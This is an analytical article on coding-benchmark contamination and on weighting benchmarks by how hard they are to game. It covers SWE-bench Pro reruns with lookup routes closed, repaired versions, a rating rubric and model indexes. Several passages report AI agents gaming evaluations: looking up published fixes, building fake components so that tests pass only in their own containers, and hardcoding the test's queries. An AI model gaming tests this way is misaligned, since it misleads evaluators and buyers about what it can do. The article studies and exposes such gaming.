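| SWE-bench Pro | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
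| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 point |

Opus 4.8's score fell by far less than 63% because the model could solve most of the looked-up tasks unaided. It passed about 637 tasks in the standard harness and had looked up answers for 63% of those, or about 401. Closing the lookup routes lowered its score by the equivalent of 103 tasks. If this affected only the looked-up tasks, the model still solved about 298 of the 401, or 74%. When Anthropic reran the BrowseComp questions that Claude had answered by unintended means, the model got 8 of 11 right, or 73%. Dan and colleagues report that when Scale AI blocked GitHub for a leading model that had copied 351 solutions, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. The three experiments differ, but each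 suggests that counting every lookup as a failure would push a score far below the model's ability.

Blocking internet access also removes documentation that an agent could legitimately use. But if that were the main cause of the drops, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than a point.

Datacurve attributed a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes to lookup, which would be about 13 points of a 53% score, yet the model lost almost nothing in Cursor's strict harness. It may have been able to solve nearly all of those tasks anyway, or it may have looked up fewer answers in Cursor's harness than in the runs Datacurve reviewed. The second explanation is plausible because prompts affect how often agents try to cheat. Jain notes that they tried more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor doesn't report how often Opus 4.6 retrieved a fix, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

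### The ranking with the routes closed

Cursor published a fuller table for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. The table below sorts Cursor's 18 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, by score in the strict harness.

| Strict rank | Configuration | Strict score | Standard score | Standard rank | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opus 4.8 (max) | 82.0% | 91.2% | 1 | 9.1 |
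| 2 | Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 80.7% | 88.9% | 2 | 8.2 |
| 3 | Opus 4.7 (max) | 80.5% | 84.8% | 3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | Opus 4.8 (high) | 79.3% | 83.1% | 5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 78.6% | 83.7% | 4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | Opus 4.8 (medium) | 77.8% | 81.9% | 6 | 4.0 |
| 7 | Opus 4.7 (high) | 77.8% | 81.4% | 7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.1% | 76.3% | 15 | 0.3 |
| 9 | Opus 4.7 (medium) | 75.7% | 77.3% | 12 | 1.6 |
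| 10 | Opus 4.6 (high) | 75.2% | 76.1% | 16 | 0.9 |
| 11 | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 75.2% | 79.0% | 10 | 3.8 |
| 12 | GPT-5.5 (high) | 74.7% | 77.3% | 13 | 2.6 |
| 13 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 74.4% | 77.8% | 11 | 3.4 |
| 14 | Opus 4.8 (low) | 74.4% | 79.5% | 8 | 5.2 |
| 15 | GPT-5.5 (medium) | 74.2% | 75.3% | 18 | 1.1 |
| 16 | GPT-5.4 (high) | 73.3% | 76.8% | 14 | 3.5 |
| 17 | Opus 4.7 (low) | 72.6% | 75.9% | 17 | 3.3 |
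| 18 | Composer 2.5 | 71.6% | 79.2% | 9 | 7.5 |

The top seven stay the same, except that two of them swap places. Below them, the order changes a lot. Composer 2.5 falls from 9th to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from 15th to 8th. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.76.

Many of these moves could be noise, since the bottom eleven configurations are within 5 points of each other in both harnesses. Jain doesn't give error bars or the number of runs, so the noise has to be estimated. If a tenth of a configuration's results change from one run to the next, its drop has a standard error of √(0.10/300), or 1.8 points, and must be at least about 3.6 points to be statistically significant. Ten of the 18 drops are that large. All 18 scores fell, which would almost never happen by chance if closing the routes made no difference.

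It takes stronger evidence to show that two configurations really changed places. The change in the lead between them involves four scores, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 2.6 points, and it must be about 5.1 points to be significant. Of the 153 possible pairs, 30 changed order. Only four of those changes pass the threshold, and all four involve Composer 2.5:

- Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 (max) to 4.5 behind, a change of 7.3 points.
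- Against Opus 4.6 (high), the change was 6.7 points.
- Against GPT-5.5 (medium), it was 6.5 points.
- Against Opus 4.7 (medium), it was 5.9 points.

If a fifth of the results change between runs, only the first of these is still significant, and just barely. But many of the scores don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, so they may be averages over several runs, which would reduce the noise. The results on SWE-bench Pro, which has more than twice as many tasks, also support the conclusion about Composer. It lost 20.7 points there, while Opus 4.6 lost less than one. But the six-place fall of Opus 4.8 (low) could easily be chance.

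Even where the order held, the strict scores would change a buyer's decision. Opus 4.8 at maximum effort beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappears. Raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort appears to add 8.1 points in the standard harness but adds only 2.8 in the strict one. A customer who pays for the extra effort to fix unsolved bugs should expect a gain closer to 2.8 points.

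### Two repaired versions

Two groups have since tried to repair SWE-bench Pro. Pujun Zheng and colleagues released *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* in September 2026. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks websites that host code, hides leftover test files and rewrites 102 tasks that earlier audits or users had reported. Zheng and colleagues checked the rewrites by having models try the tasks. With the leaks closed, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed only 15 it had previously failed. Random variation alone would have made the two numbers about equal. The net loss of 171 tasks would be 23 percentage points on the full public set.

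Scale AI's own repair, V2, came out in October and went further. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that AI audits had flagged. When a description lacked something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution then had to solve the new version. If the tests were wrong, Scale AI usually dropped the task. It repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

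Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but the two percentages measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, Scale AI changed only grading files, for example to make the grader run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's test suite.

The repairs show how badly some faults had held models back. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test checked for the name "Sample", but the description didn't mention having to remove the ending ".app". No model configuration solved the original task, but five solved it once the description mentioned the ending.

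To prevent lookup, V2 lets the agent contact only the model itself and grades its code in a clean container. The clean container mattered even with internet access blocked, because some agents that couldn't download a software component built a fake one outside their submitted code. Their solutions passed in the agents' own containers but failed in the clean ones.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of V2 and Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, so the repaired test can't separate the best models. Scale AI offers 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. But with so few tasks, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 4 points. Scale AI chose these tasks partly because some models had failed them, which tends to lower those models' scores in particular.

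V2 also doesn't prevent memorisation. The projects published their fixes before the tested models came out, so the models may have trained on them, and blocking internet access can't undo that. Some of the tests also still accept wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the 642 tasks and found that 23 had a wrong solution that passes. The share across all 642 is probably between 15% and 31%. One of the wrong solutions was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a list of the 16 queries in the test.

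A model would need to know the hidden tests to write that list, so V2's closed network blocks the easiest way to exploit this weakness. A model that remembers the tests from training could still write the list.

### Is looking it up a skill?

Good programmers search for existing fixes, and many employers would be annoyed if one spent a day on a problem someone had already solved. On this view, Opus 4.8's 87.1% is the realistic score, and 73.0% shows how the model performs under an artificial restriction. ProPakistani suggests more mildly that the result may show how attentive Claude is to its surroundings. Jain accepts that some tests should allow broad access, because using the surrounding context is part of what they measure.

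The objection is right about some work, such as applying a published security fix to an older version of a program. But most bugs that a company wants fixed have no finished solution online, and the company's code history can't contain changes that haven't been made yet. An agent that relies on finding finished solutions will do worse on the job than on the test. SWE-bench Pro's scores are supposed to reflect the ability to solve software problems, so looking up answers inflates them. An evaluator who also cares about search can report both scores, or write tasks in which the model has to find and adapt an existing fix.

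These studies also warrant caution because the groups behind them have commercial interests. Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its article recommends tests made from private code, like its own CursorBench. Datacurve criticized SWE-bench Pro on the day it launched a replacement. Scale AI also sells training data and has its own benchmark to defend.

Their interests differ, though. Cursor reported that its own model had the largest drop in the study, and Scale AI published evidence that a model had copied 351 answers on Scale's own test. CAIS, which doesn't sell a coding model, documented the same two routes. So there's little doubt that the leaks were real and that models used them. The size of the effect for a particular model is less certain, and no outside group has repeated Cursor's comparison of 18 configurations. Datacurve's claims about the quality of its rival's graders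 most need independent confirmation, since they depend on Datacurve's own judgements and support its sales pitch.

### Rating the coding tests

The seven-line rubric gives very different results for SWE-bench Pro as developers first used it, for V2 and for DeepSWE. The DeepSWE column below applies to models whose training data ended before the benchmark came out on 26 May 2026.

| Line | SWE-bench Pro, original containers, run by a developer | V2, run by Scale AI | DeepSWE v1.1, run by Datacurve |
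|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of questions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reachability of answers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Strength of grader | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on submissions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renewal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independence of the tester | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Measured inflation | 0 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 0 | 5 to 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Rating | Low | Low | Medium |

The original gets 0 for its grader because BenchJack's attack achieved a near-perfect score without solving the tasks. A rater in February 2026 wouldn't have known that or seen Cursor's results. But the rubric, which has the benefit of hindsight, would still give a low rating because the tasks and their fixes were already public. OpenAI's earlier check of whether models could recite the fixes was useful evidence about memorisation, but it couldn't show whether an agent would open the project's history.

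DeepSWE's medium rating won't last, because Datacurve has published the tasks and reference solutions, and later training data may include them. For a model trained on that later data, the exposure score falls to 0 and the total falls to between 4 and 6, which is a low rating.

Ratings also depend on which models are tested. A rater who measured inflation on SWE-bench Pro with Opus 4.6 alone would have found less than a point and given the test 2 for that line, while the same measurement with Opus 4.8 would have led to a 0. Newer models aren't always worse. When Scale AI left the network open on V2, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs (5%), while Opus 4.8 had found the fix online in 57% of its runs in Cursor's harness. The tasks, prompts and harnesses differed, so this doesn't prove that Opus 5 is less inclined to look things up. Still, a rating should name the models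 used to produce it as well as the date.

### Scores with an audit trail

Most of this evidence came from outsiders or arrived months after people had started using the scores. Ganhotra proposes a rule to change that: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
- any names or other details that the tests require but the descriptions omit
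- what the evaluator did to prevent leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Developers already disclose some of this in footnotes. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement because of evidence of memorisation, and that a footnote in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 announcement mentions screens that flagged some problems as memorised. Neither note helps readers compare the two models, because both companies still lead with the full score. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, similarly complains that four major releases in one week of September 2026 gave very little information about the harness, prompts or tools behind their coding scores.

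OpenAI's audit falls short of the rule because the company published its totals but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who had saved the models' results could have recalculated their scores without the 249 tasks the engineers rejected and checked whether the ranking changed. Cursor's article does better, since it gives two scores for each configuration and explains how Cursor closed the routes. It would still need to add the number of runs and the result for each task, which would let readers calculate the noise instead of guessing at it.

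Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as CursorBench and OpenAI's Expert-SWE, whose results no outsider can check. The rule is harder to apply there, because listing a private test's hidden requirements would reveal part of its content. Confidential outside review, as for other private tests, would partly solve this problem. Secrecy is no reason to withhold such a list for the public part of SWE-bench Pro, since its tasks and fixes are already online.

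## Weighting benchmarks by their rating and ranking the models again

Suppose a buyer is comparing two models, X and Y, on three tests. A rater has scored each test from 0 to 1, where 1 means very hard to game. The score could be the test's points on the seven-line rubric divided by 14, with a cap for any test in the low band. All the numbers here are invented.

| Test | Rating | Model X | Model Y |
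|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 94 | 84 |
| B | 0.6 | 70 | 71 |
| C | 0.9 | 50 | 56 |
| Plain average | | 71.3 | 70.3 |

X wins the plain average by a point, but only because of its 10-point lead on the test that is easiest to game. The buyer can drop that test, give it less weight, correct its scores, or widen their error ranges. These methods don't all rank the same model first.

### Four ways to use a rating

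Dropping every test rated below 0.5 leaves B and C, and Y wins 63.5 to 60. The rule is easy to explain, and it removes all the inflation from test A. But a small change to a rating near the cutoff can add or remove an entire test. The buyer also loses whatever only the dropped test measured. If A was the only coding test, the new average doesn't cover coding.

Weighting avoids the cutoff. Each test counts in proportion to its rating:

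index = (*r*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub> + *r*<sub>C</sub>*s*<sub>C</sub>) / (*r*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub> + *r*<sub>C</sub>)

where *r* is a test's rating and *s* is the model's score on it. For X this is (0.2 × 94 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.9 × 50)/1.7, or 62.2. Y gets 64.6 and wins.

Weighting reduces inflation in the index but doesn't remove it. Test A still has 12% of the weight, so 15 points of inflation there would add 1.8 points to the index. The weights can also unintentionally change how much each subject counts. If most coding tests have poor ratings, for example, coding will count for less. To prevent this, the rater can fix each subject's share first and use the ratings only to divide that share among the subject's tests.

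Correcting the scores works best when someone has rerun the test with the ways to cheat blocked, as Cursor did for two coding tests. Suppose a rerun of test A lowers X from 94 to 92 and leaves Y at 84. X then keeps its lead, with a plain average of 70.7 to Y's 70.3, because it had barely exploited the weak test.

Correcting scores for inflation is fair only if the auditor reran both models being compared. Otherwise, the model that the auditor didn't rerun keeps its inflated score. A benchmark's rating can't replace the reruns because it doesn't measure how much each model's score is inflated.

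When there is no rerun, the buyer can use each rating to set a limit on the inflation, say 15 points on test A, 6 on B and 2 on C. The limits average 7.7 points, so X's ability lies between 63.7 and 71.3 and Y's between 62.7 and 70.3, before allowing for noise. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the buyer has no good reason to prefer either model on the plain average. Of the four methods, this one best reflects the uncertainty in the scores, but it is often the least helpful, because a few weak tests leave most leading models tied when the buyer has to choose one.

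### Penalising the same fault twice

These methods can be combined, but a rater can easily count one fault twice. The rerun that lowered X to 92 on test A used a version of the test that is harder to game, so that version deserves a better rating, perhaps 0.8. With that rating, X wins by 69.8 to 69.7. If the rater uses the corrected scores but keeps the old rating of 0.2, X gets 62.0 and Y gets 64.6. Y wins by 2.6 points because the rater has removed the inflation from the scores but still marks the test down for it.

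If the owner of a published index has already given private tests extra weight to discourage gaming, multiplying those weights by a gaming resistance rating penalises the public tests a second time. It's safer to start from the scores on the individual tests. Adding an error range to a weighted index is fine, though, because the range shows how uncertain the result is without lowering any model's score.

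### How much weight should the ratings carry?

A rater can make the ratings matter more or less by raising each one to a power *k* before using it as a weight. If *k* is 0, all tests count equally. If *k* is 1, a test rated 0.2 gets a third of the weight of a test rated 0.6, though the ratings don't imply that exact ratio. As *k* grows, the best-rated test's share of the total weight approaches 100%.

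| *k* | Weight of test A | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 71.3 | 70.3 | X by 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 68.64 | 68.65 | Y by 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 66.2 | 67.1 | Y by 0.9 |
| 1 | 12% | 62.2 | 64.6 | Y by 2.4 |
| 2 | 3% | 57.4 | 61.4 | Y by 4.0 |

The order flips near *k* = 0.25, where test A has 27% of the weight instead of 33%. So even a rater who trusts the ratings only slightly should prefer Y.

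Statistics can help the rater choose *k*. If several tests measure the same ability with independent errors, the most precise average weights each one by 1 divided by the variance of its error. Suppose inflation on the three tests is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to their limits of 15, 6 and 2 points, and noise adds a standard error of 2 points on each test. The variances are then 22.75, 7 and 4.33, which gives the tests 11%, 34% and 55% of the weight. These weights are very close to those from *k* = 1. Different limits would produce different weights, but the rater would have to justify a claim about inflation instead of an arbitrary exponent.

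Another useful check is how wrong a rating would have to be to change which model leads. At *k* = 1, X takes the lead only if test A's rating is above 0.6, three times what the rater gave it.

A broader check is to try every possible set of weights. X wins under 57% of them, so the result depends on the choice of weights. But most of those sets give test A more weight than a better-rated test. X wins under only 3% of the sets in which B counts at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B. Two people who agree on the order of the ratings should therefore nearly always pick Y, even if they disagree about the exact ratings.

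### Putting the scores on a common scale

None of this works if the scores are in different units. Some tests report Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons and can run into the thousands, and a few hundred Elo points would swamp any difference between percentages. Artificial Analysis converts the Elo rating from one of its tests with a fixed formula:

scaled score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

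The index sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, or 65.6 on a scale of 100. A 100-point Elo lead adds 5 points on that scale, which adds 0.75 points to the index because the test has 15% of the weight.

A 5-point lead also means more on a test where models' scores are nearly identical than on one where they range from 10% to 90%. Some analysts therefore divide each lead by the standard deviation of all models' scores on the test. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points on test A, 10 on B and 12 on C. X's lead on A is then 2 standard deviations, while Y's leads on B and C are only 0.1 and 0.5. The order now flips near *k* = 0.83 instead of 0.25, and at *k* = 1 Y barely wins.

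Dividing scores by their standard deviation can undo much of what the ratings were meant to do. The best models' scores often bunch together on old, widely copied tests, and the small standard deviation magnifies any lead on them. A fixed scale like the one for Elo also has the advantage that adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. Raters should choose a scale before anyone sees which model it favours.

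### Artificial Analysis' index through 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best-known index to have shifted its weight toward tests that are harder to game. It went through five main versions in 2026. The table gives each test's percentage weight in the last four.

| Test | v4.1 (June) | v4.2 (Sept.) | v4.3 (Sept.) | v5.0 (Oct.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, office projects (private) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
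| AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge (private) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| CritPt, physics research (private) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AutomationBench-AA, business software (private) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0, coding (private) | – | – | – | 15 |
| GDPval-AA, professional tasks | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| τ³-Banking, customer service | 14 | 5 | – | – |
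| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode, scientific coding | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 6 | – | – | – |
| GDP.pdf, professional documents | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks | – | – | – | 15 |
| Private total | 18 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

"Private" includes CritPt, whose answers were held out even when its questions weren't. Artificial Analysis described the 40% in v4.2 as double the earlier figure, which implies 20% for v4.1 rather than 18%. It may have rounded or counted slightly differently.

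Version 4.0, in January, had a different purpose, which *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes as a move from saturated knowledge tests to harder business ones. Artificial Analysis removed three tests (MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition) and added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. According to the news site Aigazine, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had shared first place at 73 under the previous version. Under the new one, GPT-5.2 came first with 51. Removing a test on which two models score near the maximum can break a tie even if neither has gamed anything, so the new order is poor evidence about gaming.

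In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) again changed the index mainly to make it harder, upgrading its agent tests and removing a saturated instruction-following test. Claude Fable 5 led v4.1 with 60, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. Fable 5 wasn't available to customers at the time, so buyers were choosing between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were one point apart.

The September update was the first explicitly meant to prevent gaming, and it didn't change the leader. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was first with a score of 66 on 1 September. It was still first when the update, v4.2, arrived three days later, with GPT-6 Astra second. This is only weak evidence that Fable's lead didn't depend on gaming public tests, because the update also added new subjects.

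Later that month, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on v4.3 of the index. Fable's score fell because the tests had become harder, not because the model had become worse. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, records the index version and date with every score because comparisons across versions mix changes in the tests with changes in the models. Part of Astra's gain relative to Fable came from a public test, the new edition of Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 52.0% for Fable on that test, a gap worth 0.7 points on the index.

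Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on v4.3, 5 points behind the leaders. Coding made up only 20% of the index, so a model could be 10 points better than a rival at coding and gain just 2 points overall. A much better ranking for Muse Spark 1.3 on a published coding test would therefore not be enough to show that Meta had tuned the model to that test. The model had also ranked fourth on AA-Briefcase, which is private, so there's no general pattern of it doing much worse on hidden questions. Both of v4.3's coding tests were public, so the index had no private coding test that could have exposed gaming until FrontierCode was added in October.

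### Privacy or new subject matter?

Version 5.0 changed the order much more. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Google's new model at 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* put the Chinese company Moonshot's model in fourth place with 55, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had passed GPT-6 Astra. Days later, version 5.0 scored Astra at 57, Sol at 55, Argon at 50 and Kimi at 46.

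The scores on individual tests mostly don't support the conclusion that Argon and Kimi had been gaming the public tests and that the private tests revealed it. The table below breaks down the 12-point gap between Kimi and the new leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), and Artificial Analysis published the rest.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to Opus's lead |
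|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (public) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (public) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (private) | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt, hard subset (private) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | about 0.5 |

The two public tests and the two private ones each have 25% of the weight. The public pair accounts for 6.9 points of the gap and the private pair for 4.7. If Kimi's scores on public tests were inflated, the gap there should be smaller, but it is larger. Kimi was much weaker at the scientific research tasks and expert questions that v5.0 emphasises.

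Other models fit this explanation too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on the private coding test, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%, but only 13% on the public research tasks. Argon leads AutomationBench-AA, a private test, with 78%. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the previous Kimi model ranked second on the private AA-Briefcase, with 1543 Elo points to Claude Fable 5's 1574.

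Gaming is still possible. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers may have had little time to tune models for it, in which case it would have been about as hard to game as a private test. Kimi's best result was first place with 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public and had been in the index for over a month. That result could reflect tuning or a real strength in command-line work.

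Comparing public and private questions on the same subject would be much more informative. Artificial Analysis could run this twin test on later models, because alongside v5.0 it released a public subset of AA-Omniscience, adjusted so that models scored about the same on it as on the private set. Until someone runs that comparison, the move to 60% private tests is best defended as a precaution, since it hasn't been shown to remove a known amount of inflation.

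### An index that fits difficulty instead

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index in a different way. Nobody assigns weights by hand. A statistical method called item response theory, which originated in human testing, estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from all the available scores. In its usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

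where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* its steepness, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points below the difficulty should score 27% and one 10 points above it should score 73%.

According to Vyas, who compiles data on language model benchmarks, the index draws on 37 benchmarks, and its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks automatically lose influence among the best models because the fitted curve is nearly flat close to 100%.

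But the fit has no term for gaming. If every model's score on a test is inflated by a similar amount, the fit underestimates the test's difficulty, and capability estimates hardly change. If only one model's score is inflated, some of the inflation raises its capability estimate. Suppose a leak raises a model's score from 27% to 50% on a test with a steepness of 0.1. On that test alone, the model would appear 10 points more capable. The median model in Vyas's data has results on 8 of the benchmarks, so if all 8 counted equally, the leak would raise its estimate by a little over a point. That is more than half of GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on this index.

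A rater could give scores from poorly rated benchmarks less weight in the fit, and could also look for scores far above what the fit predicts. Such a score on a single public test is a reason to audit the model, though the model may just specialise in that subject.

The same two models now lead both indexes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model first with 65, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also the top two on Epoch AI's index. The two organisations combine their tests very differently, so the weighting method probably isn't why these two models lead.

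Even one company's figures can make a model look nearly level with its competitors or far behind them, depending on which figure a buyer reads. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index.

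### Can the index's owner be trusted?

Giving private tests more weight gives whoever writes them more power over the rankings. Artificial Analysis wrote two of v5.0's tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together carry 30% of the total weight and half of the weight given to private tests. It also has AI companies as customers. It advertises benchmarking help and subscriptions for "leading AI labs and enterprises" from $3,000 a quarter, and it tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before release.

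In its defence, outsiders wrote the other half of the private tests, and Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, its harness and sample tasks. It also publishes scores on individual tests, so readers can check how much depends on the in-house ones. The v5.0 announcement gives scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on four tests written by outsiders, which together carry half the total weight. Astra averages 58.7 on these and Opus 57.3, using Astra's CritPt score at high effort, which may differ from its score at maximum. Opus's 1-point overall lead therefore comes from the other five tests, which include both in-house ones. Opus may just be better at that work, so this doesn't show bias, but buyers shouldn't assume that outside tests have settled the lead.

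Another worry is that AI judges might prefer the style of models from their own company. On AA-Briefcase, language models decide which of two reports has the better analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis divides these comparisons evenly among three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a single judge deciding each comparison. This reduces any favouritism to about a third of what using one judge for every comparison would cause.

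Judges favouring their own companies' models probably has a small effect on the total. If the Claude judge picks a Claude report 60% of the time when it should be 50%, and the other two judges are fair, Claude's overall win rate rises to 53.3%. That adds about 23 Elo points, or less than 0.2 points on the index. If Claude were the only judge, the gain would be about 0.5 index points. If all three judges favour their own companies, the effects partly cancel out among those companies, but Meta and Moonshot, which have no judge on the panel, would lose a little to all three.

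Changes in grading can matter more than that. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models on three tests and updated a fourth test. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, enough to pass several models with similar scores. Other tests avoid this problem. In AutomationBench-AA, for example, a program rather than an AI judge checks whether the agent made the right changes.

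The most basic complaint is that whoever chooses the weights can choose the winner. Artificial Analysis changed its weights repeatedly in 2026. In September, it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. That policy is sensible, but it still lets the company decide when changes take effect.

Committing to a rule in advance is a good answer to this. In the same September announcement, the company said it would raise the share of held-out tests again in v5.0. Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out weeks later, so the company can't have invented the policy to rank them lower, though it hadn't announced the exact weights. A rater can go further by publishing the ratings, the scale and the value of *k* before collecting any scores.

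It also helps to publish how far the weights would have to move to change the winner. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trails it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If its overall lead is 1 point, moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would erase it. That is most of FrontierCode's 15% weight. A buyer who needs an agent for scientific research has a good reason to make that change, but gaming resistance doesn't justify it, because FrontierCode is the private test of the two.
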